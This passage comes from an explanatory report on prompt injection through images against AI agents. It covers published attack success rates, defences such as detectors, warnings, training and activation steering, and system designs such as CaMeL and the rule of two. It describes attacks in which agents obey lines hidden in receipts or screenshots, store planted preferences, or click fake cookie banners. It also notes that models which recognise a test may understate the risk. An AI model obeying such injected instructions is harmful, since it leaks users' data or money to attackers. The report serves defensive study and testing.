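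Ghostcommit and the OpenClaw experiment both tested systems from 2026, and each demonstrates one link of such a chain. In Ghostcommit, an instruction passes from a repository to any agent that works on it. In the OpenClaw experiment, an instruction passes from one session of an agent to its later sessions. Neither attack included an instruction to pass the image on, so neither can be used to estimate $\beta$.

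An album drops old pictures as new ones arrive, but a guidance file stays in place until somebody edits it, so its recovery rate $\gamma$ is close to zero unless people check. In the model, when $\gamma$ is zero, any infection rate above zero is enough for the image to eventually spread to every agent. Contamination can also spread through a shared repository without pairwise contact between agents. Once a project has accepted a bad AGENTS.md, every developer who downloads the latest version gets a copy, and their agent loads it into context the next time it starts.

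## How often do these attacks succeed against current systems?

Published success rates for prompt injection against 2026 models range from 0 to 100 per cent, and rates for the same model can vary widely. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card, the safety report published with a new model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists the same model at 10.7 per cent on another test.

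These figures can all be right, because a success rate depends on the agent's task, the number of attempts, whether the attacker learns from failures, which safeguards are on, and what counts as success.

### What repeated attempts show

If every attempt on the graphical interface had the same independent chance of 17.8 per cent, an attacker with 200 attempts would almost never fail:

$$1-(1-0.178)^{200} \approx 1-10^{-17}$$

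The measured figure was 78.6 per cent, so the chance can't have been the same everywhere. The 17.8 per cent is an average over test scenarios, some much easier to break than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the share of $n$ scenarios broken within $k$ attempts is on average

$$P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Scenarios with a $p_i$ near zero limit this figure however large $k$ gets. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. If Opus 4.6 faced the same number, 78.6 per cent means the attacker broke 11 of the 14 scenarios, and the 57.1 per cent that VentureBeat gives for the model with safeguards means the attacker broke 8. At 78.6 per cent, three scenarios would have withstood all 200 attempts each, while attempts on the other 11 would have succeeded about 23 per cent of the time.

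The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older results for attack success rates against that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column below assumes that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of scenarios and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Measured | Same chance everywhere | Two kinds of scenario |
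|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The two-group version fits well, though it's surely too simple, and I wouldn't read much into a fit to three points.

The resistant scenarios may also be ones where the attacker never thought of a good attack, in which case a better attacker could still succeed.

A low average success rate can also include a much higher rate in one scenario. In the computer-use test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent). All 15 were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. If the average rate had applied in every scenario, at least one attempt would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

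### Browser agents with and without safeguards

For its browser test, Anthropic built 129 web environments in which the agent always encountered an attack by professional red-teamers, who are paid to test systems by attacking them. Each environment allowed ten attempts, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. The table gives results from the July 2026 card for models that reason in writing before they act.

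| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode combines probes, Anthropic's name for detectors that inspect what a tool returns, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The columns without safeguards describe the model alone, not Anthropic's Cowork product, which always runs at least the probes. Attackers succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 but in 63 per cent of scenarios.

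Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios holds only with auto mode on. Even then, it is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios, and a patient attacker might make far more than ten attempts. The Decoder reported the result under a headline suggesting that Anthropic may have solved injection in browsers, which these limits leave uncertain.

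This test is also easier for newer models. According to the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic developed the browser attacks adaptively against Opus 4.7, then used the same fixed attacks on later models. That can't account for all of the improvement, since Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8, but it makes Opus 5's 3.70 per cent less impressive than it looks.

By September the test had 110 environments. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64 per cent of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

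### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark allows comparisons between companies. It grew out of a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan kept those that transferred well from one model to another. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money. The agents' tasks cover coding, tool use and graphical computer use.

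The first version in the table had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the second had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Both columns give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
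| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Opus 5's attack success rate more than doubled in two months, but this seems to be mostly because the benchmark changed, so rates from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. It is also unfair to compare a model that the competitors attacked directly with one that they didn't, because many attacks are tailored to their original target. Anthropic therefore left such models out of the September results.

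Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. That difference would put Claude at a disadvantage, so it can't explain Claude's lead.

### One model, four rates

The clearest evidence that the attacker matters comes from Anthropic's coding tests. They use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that searches for attacks and learns from the results. It makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the rates for Opus 5, with written reasoning on:

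| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| July card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September card, same kind of attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September card, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The September tests were the first of these to include fallbacks. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk in a request, Anthropic's service can pass the request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the second row, 57 per cent of the valid responses came from Opus 4.8, which was easier to inject than the newer model.

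The jump to 90.93 per cent came from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Probes then stopped most individual attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up, and repeated attempts make them easier to notice.

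The stronger attacker had a 56.87 per cent attack success rate against Fable 5.1, with every success coming through the fallback model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is a strong result, but the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist.

### What the developers report for their newest models

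Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

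The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, still falls back to Opus 4.8 when its cyber safeguards require it. The weakness that caused Fable 5.1's coding failures may therefore persist, however well Fable 5.2 itself resists attacks.

VentureBeat reported that the Opus 4.8 card, unlike other developers' cards, gave separate injection rates for each kind of environment. Both Gray Swan comparisons above predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they don't include the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

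OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra a fall in jailbreak resistance, which led it to adjust what the model refuses. Jailbreaks are a separate matter from injection. The card also reports, as thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it is in a test. A model that suspects a test may treat an odd instruction with more care than it would in real use, and a low measured success rate would then understate the risk.

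### Do any of these tests isolate images?

Neither the July nor the September card gives a separate rate for images. In the browser test, an agent might encounter the attack in a screenshot or in the page's text, and Anthropic counts both together. The closest figure is the rate for graphical computer use, where the model works from the screen.

On Gray Swan's September benchmark, Fable 5.1 did worst in graphical computer use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and 0.0 per cent in other tool use. Help Net Security reports the same pattern for Haiku 5.5. The pattern was much more pronounced for Opus 4.6 in February.

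The screen itself may not be the cause, since the tasks differ as well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that Anthropic suspects its standard alignment training works less well in graphical settings. The evidence was that a model complied with harmful requests from its user, so it is only indirectly relevant to injection.

Shade produced the opposite ranking in September. Its attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.07 per cent of attempts in computer use (2 out of 2,800) and 9.26 per cent in coding. But the attackers and scenarios differed, and all the coding successes came through the fallback model, Opus 4.8, with none among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Opus 4.8 supplied 95 per cent of the valid responses in coding, whereas only 10 per cent of requests fell back to it in computer use. The low rate for computer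 use is also provisional, because Anthropic has not reported testing it with an upgraded attacker like the one that raised the success rate against Opus 5 in coding from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent.

The probes offer a more telling comparison. In the July card, Opus 4.8 had almost the same rate in both settings before they were switched on:

| Opus 4.8, attempts that succeeded | No safeguards | Probes on | Reduction |
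|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |

The probes may be worse at detecting instructions in screenshots than in text. *BrowseSafe++* found a similar pattern, in which detection dropped when some models had to work from pictures of pages. But there were only 14 computer-use scenarios, so one or two unusual ones could produce much of the difference.

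The cards give no results for the other visual attacks, including adversarial perturbations, text that appears when software shrinks a picture, and a product photograph that makes one guitar look like the better buy.

### Why independent tests find higher rates

Researchers outside the companies have reported much higher success rates for attacks through images. Repeat-After-Me succeeded in 47 per cent of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 85 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. WebMirage diverted agents running on older open models in 91.9 per cent of cases. Deceptive pop-ups tested by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compromised a small Qwen model in about 90 per cent of cases.

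Differences in model age explain part of the gap. Without safeguards, the browser attack success rate fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 per cent for Opus 5, and nobody has published Repeat-After-Me results for either. The WebMirage figure is little evidence of how any current commercial model would perform. But age can't explain the results for GPT-5.5, which appears in both kinds of test.

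The number of attempts could explain much of the difference between the results for GPT-5.5. A single Repeat-After-Me attempt worked 6 per cent of the time, and a search of up to 1,600 queries raised this to 47 per cent. Gray Swan's rate of 20.8 per cent within 15 attempts falls between the two. The tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they are compatible. The results for Claude fit less well. A single Repeat-After-Me attempt worked on Opus 4.7 in 4 per cent of cases, while Gray Swan's rate for its successor, Opus 4.8, was 0.5 per cent.

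Whether the attacker can practise on the target explains more of the difference in success rates. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for other models, whereas Repeat-After-Me rewrites its line of text in response to the model it is attacking. Companies also use "adaptive" loosely. For an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work, which is very different from training an attacker on the test scenarios. Of the possible explanations, this one has the most direct evidence. In Opus 5's coding results, a stronger attacker multiplied the success rate by 34 with the model and scenarios unchanged.

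Safeguards clearly lower attack success rates in Anthropic's own products, though against the stronger coding attacker they mainly raised the number of attempts needed. Developers who build an agent on the bare model don't get auto mode by default, so the figures without safeguards are a better guide for them.

An attack's success may also depend on where the image appears in the input. In the July card, Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and its probes inspect tool results. The images in Repeat-After-Me, like the café receipt, are in the user's message, so the low rates in the system cards don't cover such cases. Testing the same images in both positions would show how much the position matters.

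### Attacks outside the laboratory

Success rates don't measure how often people attempt these attacks. The memory-planting attempts that Microsoft reported in early 2026 came from ordinary businesses and used text. Researchers created the image attacks against real products: Trail of Bits' shrinking pictures, DeepKeep's InkJect, and Ghostcommit. Their work shows that an image can carry an attack into software people use, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used image attacks.

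Criminals may have little reason to use images while text works better, as it did in the memory tests by Huang, Zhang and Jia. An image works better when it is all the attacker controls, as with a seller's product photograph, or when a filter checks text but skips images, as the two code reviewers did in Ghostcommit.

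## Can models and filters be made to ignore instructions in images?

Developers can defend against instructions in images by altering the image or extracting its text with software, blocking the image with a detector, or warning the model in the system prompt. They can also train the model to give text in images less authority, or edit its internal activations as it runs. Each of these defenses has lowered attack success rates in at least one test, but most also make the model worse at ordinary work.

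### Seven defences against the same images

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences on the images they had made with Repeat-After-Me. The table gives the share of 100 cases in which the model still made the attacker's exact tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
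| Supplying the extracted text without suspected injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Supplying all the extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |

Each model had a different best defence, and no defence brought attack success close to zero on all three models. The figures are also optimistic, because Chen and colleagues made the images against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences, although adaptation had broken the two most resistant models. The test measured only attack success, not how well the models still answered users' questions.

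### Altering the image

Compression and resizing blur small print. They protected Gemini least, which is consistent with its unusual ability to follow tiny or nearly invisible text in the earlier tests. Because the attacker's line and the café's total are printed on the same receipt, a setting strong enough to make one unreadable may do the same to the other, and an attacker can use larger letters than the café did. Shrinking an image can even help an attacker who has designed text to appear at the smaller size.

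Blurring works better against adversarial perturbations, because the attack depends on fine pixel patterns that the user doesn't need. A stronger version is diffusion purification, which adds noise to the image and has a separate generative model reconstruct a clean picture. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested it on four open models, where it cut the attacks' success rate from 86 to 90 per cent to zero. But the models kept only 67.5 to 89.3 per cent of their normal scores across 13 benchmarks. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages, where the generator erased fine text. On one of the models, the average time per image rose from 2.0 to 13.7 seconds.

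An image-editing model can instead remove the suspicious text. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one to delete the instructions from each picture. Attack success on Qwen2-VL, a small open model, fell from 25.1 per cent to zero. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed for that model (49.6 to 49.3 per cent), but fell from 65.5 to 57.2 per cent for InternVL3.5-8B. The editing took about 13 seconds per image. The test was also easy, because the instructions were in a white block beside the photograph and the editor could remove them without touching anything the user had asked about.

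### Extracting the text

An ordinary text filter can search the words in an image once software has extracted them as text. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5-mini extracted the text, and the main model received it together with the original image.

Deleting suspected injections from the extracted text worked less well than keeping all the text and marking it as untrusted. After deletion, the attacker's line was still in the image. Perhaps the full text helped because it repeated that line with a label marking it as untrusted. The test didn't include the full text without a label, so it can't show how much the label contributed.

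Extracted text probably needs a label, because some models obey typed instructions more readily than instructions in images, as Balakrishnan and colleagues found with harmful prompts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes using this difference as a defence by converting all untrusted text into an image before the model receives it. This does not protect against attacks that begin as images.

Existing injection detectors performed poorly when Du and colleagues tested five of them on text extracted from screenshots. The detectors caught between 0 and 29 per cent of attacks on average. The best, PromptArmor, caught more than three-quarters of the openly worded attacks from VPI-Bench but none of the pop-ups. Other attacks in the collection worked through altered pixels and contained no text to detect. Text extraction alone took an average of 79 seconds per screenshot.

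### Detecting an attack in a screenshot

SnapGuard, a detector that Du and colleagues published in April 2026, uses no large models. It runs two low-compute checks on each screenshot before the agent acts.

The visual check measures how much the edges vary across the page. At each pixel, the program computes the gradient $\nabla x$, which is large where brightness changes abruptly, and then takes the variance of its size over the whole screenshot:

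$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|\big]\big)^2$$

An ordinary page mixes photographs, print and blank space, so it scores high. Du and colleagues argue that injected content tends to be smoother and so scores lower. In their examples, two harmless images scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. They set the cut-off at 4,450, aiming to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless images.

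The text check reads the screenshot twice, the second time after inverting all near-white pixels. Letters with a pixel value of 235 are almost invisible on a white page, which has a value of 255. Inversion turns the page black (0) but leaves the letters at 235, so they stand out. The program then searches both readings for requests to click something, give credentials, follow a link or override earlier instructions.

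SnapGuard detected an average of 66 per cent of attacks across eight kinds, raised false alarms on 9 per cent of harmless images and took 1.8 seconds per image. GPT-4o, when asked to look for injections, detected 55 per cent with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds per image. SnapGuard did worst on screenshots of web pages that contained altered pictures, detecting 13 per cent. It detected 75 per cent of a related set of attacks when it received only the picture, so the rest of the page probably made the alterations harder to detect.

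The 9 per cent average also conceals a difference that matters for agents. The false-alarm rate was 4 per cent for single pictures and 14 per cent for screenshots, and an agent may take a screenshot at every step. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task with 20 screenshots would set off at least one with probability

$$1-(1-0.14)^{20} \approx 95\%$$

Successive screenshots look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but an agent that stopped at every alarm would still be hard to use. Du and colleagues didn't test attackers who design a page to get past the detector.

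### Warning the model

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt, but its effect depends heavily on the model. Telling the model to treat text in images as data protected Gemini far better than GPT-5.5 against Repeat-After-Me. A warning about tool calls hardly affected GPT-5.5, even though it described a banner much like those used in the attack.

Warnings can also backfire. Lu and colleagues found that a general warning about injection cut attack success on Qwen2-VL from 25.1 to 10.7 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 49.6 to 42.7 per cent. Telling the model to ignore all instructions in the image raised attack success to 31.5 per cent. They suspect that such prompts draw the model's attention to the text it should ignore.

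An agent should not ignore every instruction it finds in an image. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sign reading "turn right", which may direct a vehicle around a roadblock or off a cliff. They tested agents on both misleading instructions and useful ones, such as a ban on altering a copyrighted picture. By their measure, an agent running GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, which would earn a perfect score on a test of attack success alone, but it followed only 3.7 per cent of the useful ones.

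Chang and colleagues therefore split the work among three models. One lists the instructions in the picture, another decides whether to act on them or on the user's request, and a third makes the plan. With this split, the GPT-5 agent followed 97 per cent of the useful notices and still none of the misleading ones. But the useful notices were of a few recognisable kinds, which an attacker has good reason to imitate.

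### Training the model to rank its sources

Models can be trained to follow the user's instructions over injected ones. In one common method, the developer takes an input that contains an injection and two possible replies, one that answers the user and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second. When Lu and colleagues did this to Qwen2-VL, attack success fell from 25.1 to 2.3 per cent with no extra running time. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 49.6 to 40.7 per cent, which they attribute to damage to the model's general ability to follow instructions. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell less, from 65.5 to 61.1 per cent.

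Ranking instructions by source also depends on labeling each source correctly. An uploaded receipt usually arrives in the user's own message, so the developer would have to mark the image separately as untrusted or train the model to distinguish what users type from what they attach.

### Steering the model's activations

ARGUS, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, changes a model's internal activations as the model generates text. Lu and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether Qwen2-VL was following the user's instruction or the injected one. In most layers the probes were right almost every time, which suggests that the model carries this information even when it follows the injected instruction.

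ARGUS has three stages. A probe in an early layer checks whether the input contains an injection, and if it finds none, the other stages stay off. If it finds one, ARGUS shifts the activations in a middle layer towards those the model has when it follows the user's instructions. A probe in a later layer then checks the result and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the injection.

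The shift has to be strong enough to work without scrambling the answer. Let $a$ be the activation, and let the probe's score $w \cdot a + b$ be positive when the model is obeying the injection. The program replaces $a$ with $a - \alpha w$, where

$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\|w\|^2}\right)$$

This lowers the score to $-\tau$, a typical value for a model that is following its user. If the score is 3, $\tau$ is 2 and $\|w\|^2$ is 10, then $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the new score is 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. If the score is already that low, $\alpha$ is zero and the score doesn't change. The first token gets a fixed, stronger shift. Several directions separate the two behaviours, but shifting the model along some of them also harms ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues searched for a combination that kept the answer to the user's question correct.

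On Qwen2-VL, ARGUS cut attack success from 25.1 to 0.1 per cent, left accuracy on clean images unchanged and added 3 milliseconds. It did nearly as well on InternVL3.5-8B. These are the best results of any defence here, but the attack was one of the weakest. Every test image contained an instruction to print a random string, written in black letters on a white block, and the undefended model followed it only about a quarter of the time. Each test also had just one user instruction and one injected instruction. Lu and colleagues assumed the attacker had no access to the model's weights, and they reported no attacks adapted to evade the probes.

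Nguyen and colleagues' defence, AVERT, does something similar for adversarial perturbations. After the model has answered, the program calculates how likely the same answer would be if the question had been "What is the capital of France?" A real answer about a receipt becomes very unlikely, but many perturbations force the same output whatever the user asks, so their output stays likely. A second test removes the unusual components of the image's internal signal and checks whether the answer's probability collapses. If the image fails either test, the model answers again without those components.

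Attack success fell to at most 0.6 per cent on each of the four models, and the models kept at least 96 per cent of their normal scores. The average time per image roughly doubled. Loosening the thresholds catches more attacks but also makes the model redo more clean answers. When Nguyen and colleagues let the tests flag only 0.25 per cent of clean answers, AVERT stopped 78.6 per cent of one set of attacks, compared with 99.8 per cent when they let the tests flag more than 5 per cent.

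A defence can stop an attack and still leave the user with a poor answer. On attacked images, AVERT's replacement answered the user's question properly in only 64 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for diffusion purification. CARE, an older defence in the same comparison, also reduced attack success to zero but left the models with only 5 to 56 per cent of their normal scores.

Nguyen and colleagues tested attackers who knew how AVERT worked. Images computed to survive the removal step succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time when one image had to work for many questions. Images also designed to pass both tests mostly failed even on the undefended model, because hiding the signs of the attack weakened it. That is encouraging, although 25.8 per cent is far higher than 0.6 per cent. Both AVERT and ARGUS need access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can't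 add them.

### Training and classifiers in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic combines several of these methods in its browser agent. In training, it places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. When a new attack succeeds, the company adds it to a library used to train later models and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026).

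When a probe detects an injection in a tool result, Claude still receives the page, along with a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A false alarm therefore disrupts the task less than it would with a detector that stops the task. A separate classifier then compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Because the classifier examines actions, it could catch an image attack that the probes missed. It will be less reliable when the harmful action resembles the task, as with the email replies in VPI-Bench.

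Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show that a filter can quickly become less effective as attacks change. In November 2025, new safeguards cut attack success by about four-fifths, from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, against the company's automated attacker. Against a later set of attacks from professional red-teamers, the strongest safeguards from that November cut it by only about one-twentieth, from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the grading and the model's reasoning settings between the two tests. Updated probes and the action classifier brought the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5, in line with its system card, and to 0.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Neither account gives a separate rate for images.

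### Can a filter ever be good enough?

Filters arguably cannot give a guarantee, because a detector learns the boundary between harmful and harmless inputs from examples, and any boundary learned this way is wrong in places. An attacker who can keep trying will look for those places. A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two detectors that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they missed the same attacks, and an attacker will pick the images that pass both. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90 per cent for most of them.

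Some critics think this rules out relying on filters at all. Early safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent, but Willison (2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that autonomous browsing could be a good idea without fully reliable protection. Anthropic also describes a 1 per cent rate as a meaningful risk.

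One reply is that security rarely offers guarantees, and a lower success rate still makes attacks harder. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 9 on average at a success rate of 11.2 per cent and about 71 at 1.4 per cent. Each failed attempt is also a chance for someone to notice the attack and add it to the next round of training.

How much protection a low success rate gives depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone who has to show a doctored receipt to one particular victim may get only one try, and a low rate is then real protection. An attacker who rehearses on their own account can keep trying, paying only for the queries. If an image planted on a popular page works 0.3 per cent of the time, 100,000 visits by agents would still yield about 300 victims. Filters are therefore well worth having, but a developer shouldn't rely on a filter alone when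 letting an agent move money.

### Instructions that matter only later

SnapGuard's input is a single screenshot, without the user's request, earlier screens or the agent's later actions. This may be enough to detect an instruction such as "click here now". Du and colleagues leave sequences of screens to future work.

The receipt line about sending expense claims to a bookkeeper is different because it contains no request for a click, a password or immediate action. By the time it does harm, the agent has stored it as a preference, and the image may no longer be available to inspect.

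Better detection within images can't fully solve this problem, because the same image can be harmless or harmful depending on facts outside it. An invoice with new bank details, for example, may be genuine or fraudulent, and a filter that receives only the image must treat both cases the same way. An attacker can also split an instruction between two images, neither of which means much alone.

Visual Memory Injection poses a similar problem for defences that examine the model's answer, because the model's first answers are correct. AVERT could test each later answer while the photograph was still in the context, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't try it on conversations of this kind. If the harness has replaced the photograph with a summary, a defence that works on visual tokens has nothing left to examine. The check has to be repeated before the agent acts on stored text, and it has to include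 a record of where that text came from.

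## Can the surrounding system limit the damage?

Even if every filter fails and the assistant obeys the extra line on the receipt, it can leak the bank statement only if it can both open the mailbox and send a message to a stranger. The harness controls both abilities. A developer can therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes take over the model, and limit what the model can reach.

### The rule of two

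Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that are dangerous in combination: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. Until models can reliably detect injections, the rule allows an agent at most two of these in one session without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule builds on a similar warning by Willison, who called the combination the "lethal trifecta".

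The receipt assistant has all three. For a question about the total, the developer can remove one without affecting the answer, because adding up a bill doesn't require a mailbox. An expenses assistant is harder to restrict because it has to read receipts, look up earlier claims and send new ones. Under Meta's rule, it could send claims only to known addresses or with someone's approval.

An agent can also change its permissions partway through a task. In Meta's example, it browses the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because whatever the agent read on the web is still in its context.

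The rule covers a single session, so memory makes it harder to apply. If the false preference about a bookkeeper entered memory in March, a session in June contains untrusted input even though the user has uploaded nothing. Permissions are also often broader than the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

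### A planner that never reads the receipt

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted material, while a quarantined model reads that material and has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published CaMeL, which adds an interpreter. The interpreter is an ordinary program that runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

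For the café receipt, the planner receives the user's question but not the picture. It might write a plan like this:

```
total = read(receipt, "What is the total?", number)
reply(total)
```

The quarantined model receives the picture, including the extra line. Even if it follows that line, it has no email tool to call, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The plan contains no email command, and nothing printed on the receipt can add one. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, for instance by getting the model to return £234.00.

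Now suppose that the user asks the assistant to send last month's bank statement to the address on the receipt, to settle a disputed payment:

```
address = read(receipt, "What is the email address?", email address)
send(to = address, attach = bank_statement)
```

Here the attacker doesn't need to change the plan, only to print a different address. The interpreter can catch this because it has recorded that the address came from the receipt. When it computes a value from several others, the result takes the label of the least trusted one:

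$$\text{trust}\big(f(v_1, \dots, v_n)\big) = \min_i\ \text{trust}(v_i)$$

A policy can then stop private files from going to an untrusted address, or ask the user first. Security researchers call the choice and order of actions control flow, and the values that pass through them data flow. Separating the planner from the reader protects control flow by design, but the safety of data flow depends on how good the policies are.

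The design works badly when the untrusted material defines the task. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's email says, the planner can plan almost nothing from that request.

### Planning for an unseen screen

A developer can write a policy for a command to send an email because its meaning is clear, but a command to click at a point on the screen might log in, delete a file or buy a guitar, depending on what is there. A planner that can't see the screen also can't locate anything on it.

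In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the whole task in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A quarantined vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo, a test in which agents use text-based tools, averaged 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches.

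Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 desktop tasks without protection. Under this design, the protected agent completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The study's claim that the design retains up to 57 per cent of performance is based on the second figure, which applies in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

An attacker can still influence which branch of the agent's plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans include a step to close cookie banners, so they drew a fake cookie banner inside an advert, and the agent clicked it. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack for one type of advert but not for another. A second model couldn't reliably tell fake banners from real ones without making the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

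*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in the same system, which it calls CaMeL-CUA. When asked to upvote a forum post, the system downvoted a different one in 4 of 5 runs because of content planted on the page. The plan ran exactly as written, but the vision model had returned the wrong coordinates.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

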